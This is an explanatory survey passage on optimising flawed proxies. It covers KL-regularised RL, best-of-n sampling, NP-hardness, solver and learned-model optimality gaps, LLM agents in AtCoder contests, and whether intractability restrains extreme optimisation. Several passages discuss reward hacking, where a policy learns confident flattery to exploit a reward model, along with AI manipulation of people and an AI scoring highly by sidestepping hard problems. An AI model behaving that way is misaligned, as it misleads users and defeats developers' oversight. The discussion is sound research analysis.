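Suppose that the reference policy produces only three replies, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and that the proxy scores them 6, 7 and 9. Only differences in score matter, so we can subtract 6 from each to get 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.201. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.346, gives the probabilities in the third column below.

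| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d (score 6) | 90% | 82.3% | 66.9% | 16.1% |
| a, c, d (score 7) | 9% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| a, b, c, d (score 9) | 1% | 4.1% | 14.9% | 72.0% |
| Average proxy score | 6.12 | 6.26 | 6.63 | 8.28 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 2.84 |

A weaker penalty makes the rare, high-scoring reply dominate, and average true utility drops from 6.05 under the reference policy to 3.24 at β = 0.5. The odds of one reply against another change by a factor of exp(difference in score/β), which is about 400 for a 3-point lead at β = 0.5.

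The formula does not avoid NP-hardness, because for small β a reply drawn from π* is almost certain to be optimal. Suppose the utility is the independent-set utility with n features, and the reference policy includes each feature independently with probability 1/2. All the utilities are whole numbers, so every suboptimal outcome scores at least 1 less than the best. With β = 1/n, a suboptimal outcome is at most e⁻ⁿ times as likely as an optimal one, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ suboptimal outcomes. For 300 features, the chance of drawing a suboptimal outcome is below about 10⁻⁴⁰. A fast way to sample from π* would therefore solve an NP-hard problem almost every time. Training only moves the policy towards π*, with no guarantee of reaching it.

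### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use the proxy without any training, by drawing n replies from the model and keeping the one that scores highest. This is direct optimisation, because the selection starts again for each prompt, but it considers only replies that the model happens to write. Its distance from the original model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the model's replies that score below a given reply. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n draws could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which equals log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that no two replies tie, and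 ties make the divergence smaller.

The divergence is 1.84 for n = 16, 4.55 for n = 256 and 8.21 for n = 10,000. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69, so moving far from the original model in this way takes very many draws.

In the three-reply example, best-of-127 returns the reply with all four features 72% of the time, as often as the optimal policy at β = 0.5. But it draws 127 replies to every question, while the trained policy draws one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by selecting the best of many replies to each training prompt and then fine-tuning the model on the selected replies, so that it learns to produce similar ones in a single draw.

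### Reasoning and agents

Many systems combine amortised and direct optimisation. The Conjecture post gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, in which a trained network suggests promising moves and a search then examines them. Without the network, the search would have far too many moves to consider.

A reasoning model does something similar when it writes out its working before an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can propose a solution, check it and try another. The Conjecture post calls such reasoning a very basic form of direct optimisation. An AI agent can also run a program, read the error messages and revise the code until the tests pass or it reaches a set limit. Feedback at run time selects among the candidates that the trained policy generates.

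Reinforcement learning can increase this kind of search. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by GRPO on mathematics. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Its responses were about twice as long, and its success rate on a single attempt was 19.3%, against 10.0% for the base model.

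A small number of choices accounted for most of this gain. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the responses but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions, which suggests the trained model had learned more than a habit of pausing. A few substitutions can have large effects because each one changes the text the base model continues from.

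### Where NP-hardness enters

NP-hardness sets no minimum on the computation needed to maximise any single utility function. If developers train a model on one function with 300 features and the prompt never changes, the network can store the best list of 300 choices. Finding the list may take a long search, but that search happens only once, during training.

The hardness theorems apply when the inputs vary, as when a user supplies a different graph each time and asks for its largest independent set. There are 2⁴⁴⁸⁵⁰ possible graphs on 300 labelled nodes, so a network cannot store an answer for each one and must compute it from the input.

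The complexity class P/poly suits this situation. A problem belongs to it if, for each input size, some circuit of polynomial size gives the right answer to every input. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and a neural network of polynomial size with limited numerical precision is equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size. The definition does not limit the work needed to find the circuit, just as a network's weights may come from any amount of training.

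If polynomial-size networks could find the largest independent set in every graph, all of NP would be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently ever harder classes above NP, to its second level. Most specialists think that very unlikely. More training would not remove the obstacle, nor would random sampling or a polynomial amount of written reasoning, both of which polynomial-size circuits can reproduce. A network of practical size must therefore fail on some sufficiently large inputs, though the theorem does not identify them or limit how good the network's answers can be.

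Proxy exploitation depends heavily on whether the proxy's errors change from prompt to prompt. A reward model scores a prompt and a reply together, so each prompt could in principle be a new hard optimisation problem. But if the reward model overrates confident flattery in answers about medicine, law and cooking alike, the policy needs to learn that style only once. It can then exploit the error on every prompt without coming near the best possible score on any of them.

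Blum and Rivest's theorem shows that training is hard in the worst case. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because its objective is not concave even for a policy with a separate adjustable number for every reply (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). Gradient ascent therefore has no general guarantee of reaching the best policy quickly, though in practice it often improves the score a great deal.

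Successful training can also make search at run time unnecessary. Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most likely reply to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of any given reply is easy. But if one reply has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each position always produces it. Each token in that reply must also have a probability above one half, so no other token can be more likely.

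### Coverage and reward variance

Two other limits often matter before NP-hardness does. One is coverage, or how much probability the base model gives to good replies. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) across all prompts and replies. In the three-reply example at β = 0.5, this is 72%/1% = 72. This value is roughly the number of replies one must draw from the base model before a very good one turns up by chance.

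Foster and colleagues study algorithms that can use a model only by sampling from it, and policies with a simple mathematical form. They prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of the coverage ratio and exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. An algorithm that chooses carefully which replies to score can learn from far fewer scores than samples, even with poor coverage, but finding those replies still takes a great deal of computation.

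This bound does not rely on P ≠ NP, but it also describes a worst case. It matters most when a reply scores zero until it is almost entirely right, as with a proof checker. If each feature adds to the score separately, training can improve one feature at a time and reach replies the base model would almost never write. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step makes the computation needed depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, but an algorithm that receives useful feedback after each decision can find the right choices one at a time, with a one-in-two chance on each try.

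*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof by Davis and Recht that a common family of algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Coverage is usually much better than that. Huang and colleagues obtain a bound similar to Foster's for training a model towards its own most likely replies. Their bound can grow exponentially with reply length, but they cite several studies and report their own results in which ordinary models give good replies a reasonable probability.

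The other limit is reward variance, which measures how much scores differ among the replies the current policy tends to write. If the scores hardly differ, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly.

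Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and a high-quality reward model that stood in for true utility. One proxy kept all the rankings of the true scores but shrank the differences between them. Training on this proxy raised true reward more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own replies correctly. After one pass through the data, the correlation between a proxy's reward variance and the gain in that proxy's score was 0.98. At first, training on some inaccurate proxies raised true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, true reward levelled off sooner under those proxies and could fall.

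Reward variance also affects how soon a misspecified interaction term influences training. If the policy almost never produces a combination of features, that combination adds little to the variance unless its score is extreme. An error in its score then has little effect until the policy produces the combination more often, perhaps because each feature raises the reward on its own.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

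Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what the base model could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24.

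Results from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 percentage points on average. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points, but it also gave the model some of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability.

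Other researchers have argued that training has to run for longer. The best-known attempt is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a ProRL-trained model with its base. The trained model solved some problems that the base model did not, including instances of graph colouring, which is NP-hard in general. Across all the tests, however, there were more problems that only the base model solved. In one task, counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of the questions on the first attempt and the base model 4%. After 1,024 attempts, the trained model had solved 30% and the base model 40%.

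There is also evidence that training can teach new procedures. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long periods with almost no progress on programming and simulation tasks, followed by sudden success. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that training on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

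Zhang and colleagues tested whether making a base model's likely responses much more likely could match the benefit of reinforcement learning. They did this by sampling from the model's distribution raised to the fourth power. On easier problems this raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain. The sampling method is approximate, so it may not have reached the target distribution. Even so, the result suggests that rewards provide information missing from the model's own probabilities.

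All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The boundary they measure also depends on the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. In the task with 20 decisions, a base model that gets each decision right 50% of the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it fails any realistic pass@k test. If training raised its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it would complete the task 36% of the time. One could describe that improvement as a new ability or as greater reliability at an old one.

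Proxy exploitation often requires no new ability. Language models can already write confident, flattering replies, so training could make such replies common even if its capacity to discover new solutions were limited.

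## How close solvers and learned models come to the optimum on NP-hard problems

Researchers have to test how well a particular solver does on a particular problem, because NP-hardness proofs do not predict this. The usual measure is the optimality gap, which is the difference between a solution's value and the optimal value, as a percentage of the optimal value. If the optimum is unknown, researchers compare the solution with a proven bound or the best known solution.

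### Travelling-salesman tours

The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places, has one of the longest records. A University of Waterloo timeline starts in 1954, when George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city problem exactly. Exact solutions followed for 2,392 cities in 1987 and 7,397 in 1994. In 2005/06 a program called Concorde solved an 85,900-point problem that came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The university also reports that in March 2025 researchers finished proving that a 178-day walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea is optimal, meaning that no other order of stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time.

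A solver can prove that a tour is the shortest without trying every tour. It first solves a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of a link between two places, as long as the links at each place add up to two. The relaxed answer is never longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower bound. The solver then adds conditions that every real tour meets but the fractional answer violates, which raises the bound. If the bound is still below the length of the best tour found so far, the solver picks a link, splits the problem into tours with that link and tours without it, and repeats the process on each part. It drops any part whose bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far.

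The number of possible tours of 49,687 British pubs has more than 211,000 digits, but the solver needed only 557,271 subproblems. This still took 250 years of processor time, spread across many processors over 18 months, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. A larger tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97 processor-years in 2021, three years later. Better methods may explain part of the difference, but the number of stops alone is a poor guide to how hard a tour is to solve.

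Near-optimal tours can be found for far larger instances. The tour mentioned earlier, which is within 0.0474% of the optimum, covers the 1,904,711 places in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. According to a commenter on geeknews's forum post *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible. These percentages compare each tour with a lower bound on the optimal length, so the true gaps may be smaller.

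Worst-case theory is much less encouraging. Suppose we assume only that a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The method Nicos Christofides published in 1976 then guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the optimum, and later work has improved that figure only very slightly. Under the same assumption, guaranteeing a gap below about 0.8% is NP-hard. Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that, for points in a plane, a polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed gap above zero, but the method is too slow to be practical.

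In the 1990s David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch measured how common methods for the travelling salesman problem perform on random points in a plane. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gave tours about 25% longer than the shortest possible, and Christofides' method gave tours about 10% longer. A simple local search, which replaces two links at a time until no replacement helps, came within about 5% of the optimum, and the more elaborate Lin–Kernighan local search came within about 2%. Both local searches produced better tours than Christofides' method, although their worst-case guarantees are much weaker.

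### Why large industrial instances can be easy

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes/no variables meets every condition on a list. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check whether a circuit can give a wrong output. The resulting problems can have millions of variables, and solvers often settle them within an hour.

Most of these solvers use clause learning. The solver guesses values for variables one at a time, working out after each guess which other values follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the few guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination, whatever values the other variables take.

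Solvers work well if a few variables determine most of the rest. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called such a set of variables a backdoor in 2003. In one logistics-planning instance with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible settings, and a solver can quickly solve the rest of the problem for each setting. Finding a small backdoor can be hard, and no single measure of structure reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

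Clause learning can also settle some mathematical questions that don't come from industry. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their solver took about two days on 800 processor cores to prove that none of the more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible colourings works, and the proof was 200 terabytes.

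### Problems that stay hard at modest size

Other problems can be too hard for solvers even at small sizes. Asking whether 20 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 19 holes takes just 380 variables as a SAT problem. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind clause learning, needs exponentially many steps in the number of holes to show that they can't. A solver that relies on clause learning alone stalls, but one that can count the pigeons and holes answers immediately.

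The quadratic assignment problem is closer to a utility with interaction terms. The task is to assign facilities to locations so as to minimise traffic multiplied by distance, summed over all pairs of facilities. In 2000 Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues solved an instance with only 30 facilities, using an average of about 650 computers for a week. Heuristic search, which looks for good solutions without guaranteeing that they are optimal, had found the best layout years earlier, and the week of computing was needed to prove that no better one existed.

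Radar engineers look for strings of +1s and −1s that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible. The objective contains products of up to four entries. In 2016 Tom Packebusch and Stephan Mertens extended the list of proven optima to length 66. Heuristics produce much longer strings, but nobody knows how far from optimal those strings are. NP-hardness has no bearing on this problem, because there is only one instance of each length.

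Worst-case hardness is a weak predictor, in both directions, of how close a solver will come to the optimum. The 85,900-point tour and the 30-facility layout are both instances of NP-hard problems, and the pigeon problem is hard only for some methods.

### Neural networks against classical algorithms

The tests so far involve hand-designed programs. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared such programs with neural networks at finding the largest independent set in a graph, the problem used in the hardness proof for pairwise utilities.

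The simplest baseline is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours. The strongest, ReduMIS, combines greedy choices and local search with reductions, which are simplifications that always keep at least one optimal solution. For example, node 1 in the five-node graph from the hardness proof has only one neighbour, node 2. Some largest independent set must include node 1, because node 1 can replace node 2 in any independent set that contains node 2.

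ReduMIS ran on one processor thread for at most 24 hours. Most of the learned methods ran on one A100, a powerful graphics processor, for up to 96 hours including training, and DiffUCO could use four A100s. Where the budget allowed, Wu and colleagues trained the networks on 4,000 graphs of the same type as the test graphs. They kept the best of 20 attempts from each network and from the greedy method. The percentages below are calculated from their average set sizes, and the edge counts are averages per node. RB graphs are random graphs designed to be difficult.

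| Method | 1,000 nodes, 10 edges each | 1,000 nodes, 100 edges each | RB graphs, 800–1,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.1% below ReduMIS | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| iSCO (search on a graphics processor, no training) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| LwD (learned) | 1.5% | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| LTFT (learned) | 6.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 3.9% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| DiffUCO (learned) | 1.4% | 4.6% | 9.4% |

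On the RB graphs, all four learned methods did worse than the greedy method. On the denser random graphs, DiffUCO was at a disadvantage because its network was trained on a different kind of graph. ReduMIS does not always find the optimum, so the true gaps could be slightly larger.

This is partly because some networks had learned little beyond the greedy rule. LTFT builds its set one node at a time, and on most of the denser random graphs it chose a node with the fewest neighbours more than 85% of the time. It also never removes a node after choosing it, whereas ReduMIS can undo earlier choices. DIFUSCO proposes a whole set at once. On graphs with 3,000 nodes and 30 edges per node, local search raised its average set size from 413 to 443 nodes, compared with 452 for the greedy method and 493 for ReduMIS.

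Nearly all the methods performed about equally well on two collections of real-world networks. On graphs of Reddit discussions, even the greedy method matched the best average. The choice of optimiser made little difference because these graphs were easy.

Wu and colleagues also tested a prediction from average-case theory. In very large random graphs with n nodes and an average of d edges per node, the largest independent set has about 2n(ln d)/d nodes, and a simple greedy method finds a set about half that size. Amin Coja-Oghlan and Charilaos Efthymiou conjectured in 2015 that no polynomial-time method can find noticeably larger sets than the greedy method does. On graphs with up to a million nodes, ReduMIS consistently found sets more than 1.2 times the conjectured limit, and often more than 1.3 times.

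This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns graphs that grow without limit. A related proof assumes that each node has more than e²⁰ edges, or about 485 million, and that the graph has more than e⁴⁰ nodes. The formulas are inaccurate for graphs small enough to test. With 10,000 nodes and 100 edges per node, even the greedy method exceeds the supposed limit by a third.

### The difficulty of making training examples

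Networks trained on labelled examples face a further obstacle. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that if a program quickly generates labelled examples of an NP-hard yes/no problem, those examples come from an easier problem. The proof assumes, as most specialists believe, that NP ≠ coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

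Suppose a developer wants to train a network to decide whether a graph has an independent set of k nodes. A generator can easily make a "yes" example by choosing k nodes and adding edges anywhere except between them. For a "no" example, it could divide the nodes into k − 1 groups and join every pair within each group. An independent set can then include at most one node per group, so it has at most k − 1 nodes. But the grouping is a short proof that the answer is "no". Unless NP = coNP, many graphs without an independent set of k nodes have no short proof of that fact, so this generator never produces them.

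The argument applies to every fast generator, because its random choices always serve as a short proof:

1. A fast generator makes only a polynomial number of random choices before it outputs an example and its label.
2. Anyone who knows those choices can rerun the generator and confirm that it gives the same example and label.
3. Every "yes" and every "no" among the generated examples therefore has a short proof, which places the task in both NP and coNP.
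4. If an NP-hard problem were in both classes, NP would equal coNP, so the generated task cannot be NP-hard.

Yehuda and colleagues trained a network to decide whether one database query's results always contain another's. They labelled an initial set of query pairs with an exact solver, then made 99 variants of each pair through edits that could not change the answer. After training on 15 million examples, the network was right 94.2% of the time on new pairs generated the same way. It did much worse across the full set of 537 million pairs of a certain small size, and worse still on a balanced set of larger pairs.

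The experiment illustrates biased training data, which can also arise when the underlying problem is easy. The theorem also does not imply that the generated task is easy. Deciding whether a number has a factor below a given limit is in both NP and coNP, yet cryptography relies on the belief that this is hard. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost every generated example reveals its answer, but they only conjecture that ordinary problems show a similar, milder effect.

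The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, which does not need correct answers to train on. But training without correct answers does not guarantee good results. LwD, LTFT and DiffUCO were all trained that way, and all three did worse than the greedy method on the RB graphs.

### Language models that write solvers

The networks in that comparison take a graph as input and output a solution. A language model can instead write a program that searches for one. This makes a large difference because the program can examine millions of candidates without the model examining any. An agent allowed to install software could even run ReduMIS.

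Heuristic programming contests test this ability. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 past problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, on subjects such as delivery routes and production planning. Nobody knows the optimal solutions. Contestants submit a program, which typically gets between 2 and 10 seconds for each test input, and they are ranked by the quality of its solutions. AtCoder converts the rank into a "performance" number, usually between 0 and 3,500. The average human contestant scores 1,260.

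| Model | Method | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | one working program | 1,044 | $0.73 |
| o4-mini-high | one working program | 841 | $0.04 |
| o4-mini-high | four hours of revision | 1,520 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one working program | 832 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | four hours of revision | 1,352 | $11.13 |

During the four hours, each model tested its program, read the score and revised the code. o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs, and its average would place it in the top 22% of human contestants. It was less consistent than people with a similar contest rating, reaching 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems compared with their 56.2%. Imajuku and colleagues saw no drop in performance on contests held after the models' training data ended, which suggests that the models were not relying on memorised solutions.

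These mid-2025 results are now out of date. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the ten-hour heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The model was specially adapted, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% more points, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Each contest has its own scoring formula, so his solutions were not necessarily 9.5% better by a common measure.

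In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour contest against 804 people. The problem was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The agent called two commercial language models 4,773 times, for about $1,300 in total. Its final program built a plan greedily and then improved it by simulated annealing, a form of local search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum.

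Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests, explained that changing one step at a time rarely leads from one overall investment strategy to a better one, because the switch requires many changes together and the steps in between lower the score. The agent's program got past this by rebuilding large parts of the plan at once. The human runner-up also used large moves, but the agent's were more varied. The win was better than the agent's typical result, since its rating over all its contests would place it 66th among active contestants.

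At the next World Tour Finals, in July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in the heuristic division. The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) set a single problem over two days. The organisers chose one meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed this was hard to predict.

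The OpenAI system also won the algorithm division, where the problems have exact solutions. It solved all five, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program for using more computation, and had no internet access. These results show that language models can now design better heuristics than leading human contestants under contest conditions, but not how close either's heuristics come to the optimum.

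An agent can use this ability only if it can score candidates while it works, for example with the scoring program that the contests supply. A chat model that answers without seeing scores is more like the independent-set networks than like the contest agents.

### How the gap shrinks with more computation

Good classical solvers often come within 1% of the optimum on travelling-salesman problems, even with millions of cities. On the independent-set problems in the table, the greedy method's solutions are 4% to 9% below the best known, and the learned methods' solutions are 1% to 24% below. There is no typical figure for NP-hard problems as a whole, and in heuristic contests nobody can calculate the gap.

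The first improvements usually take little computation. On random points, simple local search cuts the excess length of a tour from about 25% to 5%, while proving a tour optimal can take centuries of processor time. Repeated sampling also has diminishing returns. If the scores of a model's attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9.

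Revision can do better than independent sampling because each attempt builds on earlier ones. On a subset of ten problems, Imajuku and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro advice about standard search methods, and its performance averaged 1,264 points at a cost of $11 per problem. They then let it develop many programs in parallel, about 1,000 in all, and keep improving the most promising. The average rose to 1,879 and the cost to $100. The gain was 837 points on problems from contests of about four hours but only 395 on problems from contests of a week or more, where people have time to devise more sophisticated methods.

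## The argument that intractability restrains extreme optimisation

Each further gain in score usually takes more computation than the one before, so a system with limited compute tends to stop short of the optimum. Some people see this as a natural safeguard, because a flawed proxy may have a terrible maximum, and a system without enough compute to find that maximum will reach a less extreme result.

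### The argument step by step

The restraint argument has four premises:

1. The worst outcomes have extreme proxy scores. Developers fit a proxy to familiar cases, so it is roughly right about those. Its largest errors concern combinations that nobody rated, and an optimiser reaches them only by pushing the score far beyond its usual range.
2. Extreme scores are costly to find. Maximising a utility with unrestricted interaction terms is NP-hard, and for some utilities it is NP-hard to guarantee even a small share of the maximum.
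3. Every real system has limited computation. Search uses time and energy, so at some point a further gain in score is no longer worth its cost.
4. A system that stops at that point ends up among outcomes similar to the ones people rated, where the proxy still agrees with true utility.

If all four hold, a flawed proxy does little damage in practice.

The argument's first premise often comes from people who worry about AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* defines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Maier and colleagues think it plausible that strong optimisation normally makes true utility fall as the proxy rises, possibly without limit. Neither claim implies that a real system will optimise that strongly, and Heylighen's calculation about 500-word answers is one reason to doubt that one will.

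### The older claim that complexity limits AI

The restraint argument is compatible with AI systems far more capable than people, provided that they do not reach the extremes of a flawed proxy. Earlier writers used complexity theory to argue for the stronger claim that AI would never become very powerful.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to two of these writers. One is Ramez Naam, who supposed for illustration that the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 (√2) times as capable as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so there would be no runaway growth. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor at 100% of its own level with very little work. Naam's projections also hold computation fixed, although a capable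 AI could acquire more.

The other is Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not fear for their jobs. His examples of what AI could already do well were chess and Go. Branwen points out that these games are computationally hard in the sense Myhrvold meant, and that programs already play both better than any person.

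Several of Branwen's other objections also apply to the restraint argument. Worst-case proofs are weak evidence of how hard typical instances are, which weakens the second premise. In competition a small advantage can decide the result, which weakens the third premise, that the last gains are not worth the resources they require. Branwen calculates that a leading chess engine of 2016 would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, enough to win 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company could likewise gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes, because profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent. Developers in such markets may pay for far more optimisation than the gain in score alone seems to justify.

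Branwen also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who accepts that P ≠ NP would limit machines but thinks it would limit human brains too. He writes that robots would only need imperfect heuristics better than people's to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Keith Adams's April 2026 essay for Pebblebed turns the old claim about capability into one about safety. Adams argues that hard problems are so common in nature that they will probably confine AIs just as they confine people, even if nobody designs the confinement. He compares this to cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem to read a message.

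Branwen's essay describes a difficulty with that comparison. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency could get around encryption in many ways without a mathematical breakthrough. It could intercept computers in the post, steal private keys or exploit bugs in common software. An AI might likewise find a way to score highly without solving the hard problem.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and human values

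Some people have the opposite worry, that hardness could stop a well-designed AI from doing good. In *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, a 2015 post on the LessWrong forum, the user 27chaos applied this worry to "friendly AI", meaning AI that promotes human values. Those values are numerous and partly contradictory, and resources are limited, so no system could satisfy all of them. 27chaos compared the search for the best compromise to the colouring problems in the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture is true, even a good approximation may be too hard to find, and an AI could fail in ways too subtle for people to notice.

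Most of the replies were sceptical. One commenter saw no reason to expect human values to be a worst-case instance, because nobody chose them to be hard to satisfy. Another noted that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will stop, yet it is easy to write a particular program that provably does. Developers likewise need one system that satisfies most human values, this commenter argued, not a method that works for every conceivable set of constraints.

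A third commenter argued that physical problems have structure that abstract graphs lack, because physical things mainly interact with what is near them. A critic objected that circuit design is local too, and engineers still run into hard instances of it. The critic also thought that average instances of most natural NP-complete problems look about as hard as the worst ones, but admitted that nobody has made this precise. Industrial SAT instances are a counterexample to this view.

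One reply came close to the restraint argument by suggesting that if human desires are too complex to predict, a superintelligent AI could not manipulate people very effectively either. The commenter thought the universe would have to be unusually malicious for an AI to manipulate people efficiently while people could not even write down constraints they would be happy with. A defender of 27chaos answered that writing down the constraints was not the main difficulty, because satisfying them might also be hard.

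Both sides appealed to the same theorems. If human desires have enough structure for a friendly AI to satisfy them, that structure could also help a manipulative AI.

### Exact search in machine translation

The best experimental evidence for the restraint argument comes from machine translation. Translation models of the late 2010s assigned every possible translation a probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the software then searched for the most probable translation. This probability was therefore a proxy for translation quality.

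The software usually used beam search, which builds translations from left to right. At each position, it extends each partial translation it has kept with every possible token, then keeps only the most probable results, for example the top ten. Greedy search keeps only one. Both can miss the most probable translation, which is called a search error.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search for comparison. It starts from the translation found by beam search. Because adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, the search can abandon any partial translation that becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. It skips most possible translations but is still guaranteed to return the most probable one.

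They translated 2,169 sentences of English news into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

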